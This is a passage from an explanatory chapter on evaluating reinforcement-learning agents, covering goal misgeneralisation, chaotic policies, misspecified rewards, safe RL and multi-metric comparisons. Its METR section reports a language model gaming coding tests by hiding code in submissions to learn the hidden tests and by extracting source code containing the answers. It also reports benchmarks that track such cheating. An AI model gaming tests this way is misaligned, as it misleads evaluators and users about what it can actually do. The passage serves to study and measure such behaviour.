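The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, because the coin always stood next to a wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

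In the same training run, the policy learned to run right and the critic learned to predict the most future reward when the agent was touching the wall. The presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's predictions, and the policy had not learned about the coin either.

#### More varied training

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere at test time. The fix is easy once someone knows which feature to vary. The 100,000 original levels differed in many ways, but not in the coin's position.

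Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal afterwards. Their system was given 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two possible goals. A person chose the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Because the agent kept learning after the shift, this result isn't comparable with a frozen policy's. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check it.

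#### Other wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line were later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time.

In a third game, the wrong goal matched the right one only imperfectly, even during training. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

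#### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low return can result from either goal misgeneralisation or a capability failure. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over all possible goals, with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over all possible rules. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation if the return is low and the first probability is higher.

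They checked the definition on a small grid, using paths built to imitate each kind of failure. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

The calculation requires a list of every possible goal, which quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In those environments, testers have to guess which wrong goals would have earned the same return in training, then build levels where those goals lead the agent to different places.

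## Failures that leave the score unchanged

When the coin in CoinRun moved, the agent's return fell, so testers could see that something was wrong. Other faults can leave the return high and steady because the reward doesn't depend on what has gone wrong. A robot may move unpredictably, or its designer may have rewarded the wrong thing. A language model may have found the answers instead of working them out. An agent may do damage that the reward doesn't account for. Testers need measurements other than the return to detect these faults.

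### Unpredictable motion

Suppose two copies of a pole-balancing policy start with slightly different pole angles. If the policy brings both poles to the same upright position, the gap between the copies shrinks. In a *chaotic* system, the gap grows exponentially until the copies behave quite differently, although both stay within a limited range of states. Even then, both copies can get a return of 500.

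The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast such a gap grows:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t \to \infty}\,\lim_{d_0 \to 0}\,\frac{\ln(d_t/d_0)}{t}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between the states of the two copies after $t$ steps and $d_0$ is their initial distance. If the exponent is negative, small gaps shrink. If it is 0.1 per step, a gap of 0.0001 doubles about every seven steps and reaches 1 after about 92. A sensor ten times as precise would delay that by only 23 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats $1/\lambda_1$, the *Lyapunov time*, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are no longer meaningful. This is a rough guide, because the useful horizon also depends on the size of the initial error.

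Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponent on seven simulated control tasks. Three were simple: moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging one up. The other four involved a two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run, and a running cheetah. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 (which learns a model of the task and trains its policy on the model's predictions) with three seeds each. The simulator was deterministic, and they estimated the exponent as follows:

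1. Draw a starting state and add a separate offset of 0.0001 for each dimension of the state.
2. Run the policy for 1,000 steps and track how the offsets grow or shrink.
3. Every ten steps, reset the offsets to a standard size and make them point in separate directions again, because otherwise they would all line up with the fastest-growing one.
4. Average the rate of growth over the run, and then over 20 starting states.

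This procedure gives an exponent for every direction. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, trajectories move apart while staying in a bounded region, which is characteristic of chaos.

When no policy acted, the largest exponent was 0 on every task, so the divergence came from the policies. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, but Dreamer V3 had positive ones. Young and Pugeault also applied the method to the sequence of rewards, and on the simple tasks the rewards converged for all three algorithms. On pole balancing, for example, Dreamer V3 averaged 979 out of a possible 1,000. Its cart and pole never settled, but they kept circling through states with high rewards.

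On the walker and cheetah tasks, both states and rewards diverged for every algorithm. In one example, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made SAC's walks clearly differ after about 50 steps, and the total rewards also differed significantly. The average return was still good, so someone looking only at that average would have missed the divergence.

#### Does divergence matter?

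The exponent describes how fast a gap grows, but not how large it becomes. Two copies of a walking robot may put their feet down at different moments and walk equally well. This difference is harmless on an empty floor, but it could cause a collision in a warehouse where other machines plan around the robot's expected position. A tester should therefore also report how far apart the copies end up, in units that matter to the user, such as centimetres.

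Young and Pugeault call unpredictable behaviour undesirable in most real-world applications. This is reasonable for heavy machines near people, but less obvious for a cart that wobbles within safe limits. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also argues against aiming for predictable dynamics, although its concern is exploration during training.

Chaos can also make training erratic, which is a stronger reason to care about it. Young and Pugeault cite a 2023 proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao that, for systems with smooth rewards and dynamics, the return varies smoothly with the policy's parameters only if $\lambda_1 < -\ln\gamma$. With a discount of 0.99, that limit is about 0.01. Dreamer V3's $\lambda_1$ exceeded it on all seven tasks, which would help explain the noisy neighbourhoods that Rahn and colleagues found around trained policies.

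The same study suggests that the exponent is a poor guide to robustness against ordinary sensor noise. Young and Pugeault changed Dreamer V3's training to penalise disagreement between three predicted futures from the same state. On the standing task, this cut the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065, but returns under noisy observations stayed about the same. On the pole swing-up task, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, yet returns improved both with and without noise. These differences are uncertain because each task had only three seeds. A perturbation curve measures tolerance of noise more directly than the exponent does.

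Estimating the exponent also requires a repeatable simulator. Nobody can return a physical robot to its starting state to within 0.0001, and random disturbances would separate two copies even under a stable policy. If the simulator includes random events, a tester can give both copies the same random draws.

#### Making a policy more predictable

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace much of the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid, for instance, depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy has no direct reason to control the arms. Their remedy begins with a policy that already performs well. They run it from 128 starting states, keep the episode with the highest return as a reference, and train the policy further to follow that reference in every observed dimension. The new reward is

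$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{1 + (\kappa d)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the agent's next observation and the corresponding one in the reference, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. These are some of the results:

| Task and algorithm | Return before | Return after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, SAC | 976 | 974 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
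| Humanoid Walk, SAC | 920 | 940 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
| Walker Walk, PPO | 961 | 904 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Humanoid Walk, PPO | 28 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

SAC's two walker policies had almost the same return, but small gaps grew about fourteen times as fast under the original policy. This is good evidence that policies with similar returns can differ greatly in predictability.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Young and Pugeault state that it lowers the exponent about tenfold for both algorithms. That holds for SAC, but PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and one rose. A low exponent also doesn't mean that an agent performs well. PPO's humanoids earned almost no reward, yet their exponents were much lower than those of SAC's successful humanoids, probably because a humanoid that has fallen over doesn't move much.

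### A reward that misstates the aim

The agents in CoinRun learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The reward itself can also be wrong, and then training the agent better may make its behavior worse.

The best-known early example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had rewarded with the game's own points. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the points come from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

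Researchers still run into such shortcuts. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) trains agents on an objective that should lead them to unstable positions, such as a pendulum balanced upright. On two of its simulated systems, the policy could instead increase the objective without limit by spinning the free joints ever faster. The paper fixes this by adding friction-like damping to those joints.

#### Five rewards for defending a network

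A return can't show that its own reward is wrong, so a comparison of reward designs needs an independent measure. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared reward designs for agents that protect a simulated computer network. In their simpler simulator, an attacker tries to take over the computers, or nodes, and the agent can scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. They trained 25 agents for each reward design and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

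Their measure of success is the number of nodes under the attacker's control. They count it both in the middle and at the end of each step and keep the larger number:

$$\mathrm{Score}_t = \max\left(m_t^{\text{middle}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If the attacker holds three nodes halfway through a step and the agent then restores one, the score is 3. An ordinary reward, calculated at the end of the step, would register only two. Lower scores are better. These are the PPO results when the attacker moves first, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 nodes:

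| Reward at each step | Mean return | Nodes under attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds no node | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 if the attacker holds every node | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Both of the above | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 for each node the attacker holds | −492.9 | 4.1 |
| −1 for each such node, plus penalties for the agent's actions | −657.8 | 5.7 |

The second row shows the clearest failure. A return of 0 is the best possible under that reward, because the agent loses points only if the attacker holds the whole network. The agents achieved this return while the attacker held nine nodes on average.

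The agent in the first row earned a perfect return of 100, even though the attacker took over a node in about 90% of steps, because the agent restored the node before the simulator calculated the reward. No agent could have prevented the takeovers, since the attacker always moved first and its attacks never failed. But a reader who saw only the return would think that no node had ever been taken over.

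Bates and colleagues describe the correlation between return and score as poor. Part of that is unavoidable, because the five rewards have different scales and their returns are not comparable. The independent score makes it possible to compare the rewards. Averaged over three orders of play, the combined reward in the third row did best, with 2.0 nodes, and the two rewards that penalise each lost node did much worse, with about 6.2 each.

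#### A blind spot in the independent score

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, represents a company network with user computers, enterprise machines and an operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt. Here the comparison included the simulator's default reward, a hand-made mixture of penalties. The sparse rewards work much as before, except that the negative one now penalises disruption of the server:

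| Reward design | Mean score | Score in the worst 5% | Server disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Default | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward had the best mean score, but their lead over the default agents was small and the confidence intervals overlapped. They also let the attacker disrupt the critical server about nine times as often, and their worst episodes were worse. The score counts a user's laptop and the critical server equally, so it doesn't reflect the difference in server disruption.

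Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparse agents may not have explored enough, which better settings might fix, or that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines, so that the attacker stays stuck near its target. They consider that sacrifice untenable for a real company. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines an average of 21.8 times in the default agents' episodes, compared with 1.3 times for the sparse positive agents. Which agent is better depends on how much a disrupted server costs the company compared with a breached enterprise machine.

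Penalising an outcome didn't reliably prevent it. Agents trained with the sparse negative reward, which penalises only server disruption, suffered the most disruptions. Bates and colleagues point out that as an agent improves under such a reward, the penalty becomes rarer and the agent has less to learn from. The default reward penalises restoring a machine, yet agents trained with it did so 86 times per episode, compared with 66 for sparse positive agents, which weren't penalised for it.

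These results all come from simulators in which the attacker follows a fixed strategy. The sparse rewards also had an advantage that other tasks may not offer, because every episode begins with the network intact or nearly intact. An agent that has to find its way to a distant goal might never earn a sparse reward. The score also requires information that a real defender would not have, so it can be used for testing in simulation but not for monitoring a live network.

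### A score earned by cheating

A good measure of success can still mislead if the agent succeeds by forbidden means. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published three very different results for one language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so a horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in one common form is

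$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. With $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta = 1$, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

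The time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts. Suppose a model tries ten eight-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon is therefore below, at or above eight hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol the range was far wider:

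| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. A model is also probably more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve, so discarding those attempts probably removes failures and inflates the result. A similar problem arises when researchers stop hopeless training runs early and treat them as censored.

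Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for a customer who wants the work done as instructed, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. If METR caught all the cheating, the model's time horizon without cheating should lie between the two extremes. These differ by a factor of more than twenty, so the range is not very informative. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

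Cheating is only one reason strong models are hard to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

Even an honestly earned score on these tasks is weak evidence of how well a model does work that a program can't check. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks are all scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

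#### Reporting the cheating rate

The obvious remedy is to report how often a model cheats alongside how often it succeeds. At least two organisations now publish cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, which lists a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, which lists rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

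The same model therefore has a cheating rate of 11% in one test and 4.1% in another, so the rate depends on the scenarios as well as the model. METR believes that the prompts and exact task instructions also influence how often models cheat, and a researcher behind CheatBench told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. Readers therefore can't simply use a cheating rate from one benchmark to correct a score from another. The most useful rate comes from the same attempts that produced the score.

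All such rates also count only the cheating that testers detect, so a model whose shortcuts are harder to detect would get a lower cheating rate and a higher success rate.

### Costs outside the reward

An agent can do its task without gaming the reward and still violate a limit on its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for distance covered and must not exceed 1.5 metres per second. One robot always drives at 1.0 metres per second, while another spends equal time at 0.4 and 1.6. They cover the same distance and get the same return, but the second exceeds the limit half the time. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a robot's mean velocity does not determine how often it exceeds a limit.

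*Safe reinforcement learning* deals with this by keeping a separate account of costs. The usual formulation is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost in an episode, and $d$ is the most that the designer will accept. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, the two robots have costs of 0 and 500 over 1,000 steps, and with $d = 10$ only the first is acceptable.

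Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but the return would then again combine task performance and violations in a single number. With a penalty of 10 per violation, an agent that earns 900 without any violations has the same return as one that earns 1,000 and commits ten. A hospital choosing a robot to drive through its corridors needs to see the task reward and the number of violations separately.

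Average cost also doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes. Ten violations in every episode and 1,000 violations in one episode out of a hundred both give $J_C = 10$. If a few violations are tolerable but a long series is dangerous, testers should also report the CVaR of the cost. For the worst 1% of episodes, the CVaR is 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Shen and colleagues point out that the expected cost at each step can settle down even if the system does not. For example, a cart that should stay in the centre might have a cost equal to the square of its distance from there. If it jumps back and forth between one unit to the left and one unit to the right, the cost is 1 at every step, just as if it stood still one unit away. Shen and colleagues therefore measure how much the whole distribution of states differs from a target distribution, and call the system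 stable if that difference stays small whenever it starts small.

The idea was tested with PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, with and without a limit on safety costs. Giving the policy an estimate of the recent distribution of velocities and a reward for matching the target improved its control of velocity. The mathematical guarantees of stability do not cover these trained policies and were checked only on a simple linear system.

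### Using several measures at once

If each measure misses something, the natural response is to use several. Nkhumise (2026), in *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on robotics, proposes to compare algorithms by exploration, robustness and long-term consequences as well as reward. Two of its measures treat learning as a journey through the space of possible policies:

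- *Effort of Sequential Learning* (ESL) is the relative distance an algorithm travels to find an optimal policy. If the direct route has length 10 and the algorithm's path has length 25, the effort is 2.5 times the minimum.
- *Optimal Movement Ratio* (OMR) is the share of movements that bring the algorithm closer to its aim, as measured by a quantity similar to regret. If 30 of 100 movements do so, the ratio is 0.3.

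Two algorithms with the same final return can differ greatly on both measures of the search, which helps a researcher see which one found its policy efficiently. But the measures describe only the search, so an algorithm could take a short path to a policy that damages a robot. Policy churn could also lengthen the path without affecting the return.

More measures also give researchers more ways to choose a winner. In MiniCAGE, agents trained with the sparse positive reward lost the fewest machines on average, while those trained with the default reward had the fewest server disruptions. When Bates and colleagues scored every agent by the default reward, the agents trained with it had the best mean, but those trained with the combined sparse reward had the best median. All four measures are defensible, so a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can make any of these three reward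 designs look best.

Comparing algorithms on more measures raises the risk that at least one will show a difference by chance. If a researcher compares two equally good algorithms on ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Lowering the risk for each measure to 0.5% brings the total back to about 5% but makes real differences harder to detect.

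A weighted total of the measures would restore a single ranking, but the weights would decide the winner, much as the penalties do in the default cyber-defence reward. It is better to set a limit for each serious harm before testing and compare only the policies that stay within every limit. If the company in MiniCAGE accepted at most 0.1 server disruptions per episode, only the policy trained on the default reward would qualify. If it also accepted at most five breaches of enterprise machines per episode, none of the four policies would qualify, and the company would need a different agent.

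Limits work only for harms that someone has thought of. Nkhumise therefore argues that researchers have to watch an agent carry out its policy as well as score it. Anyone who watched the boat race would have noticed the burning boat going in circles. Watching is far less likely to reveal rare faults, which may not occur in the few episodes a person has time to watch.
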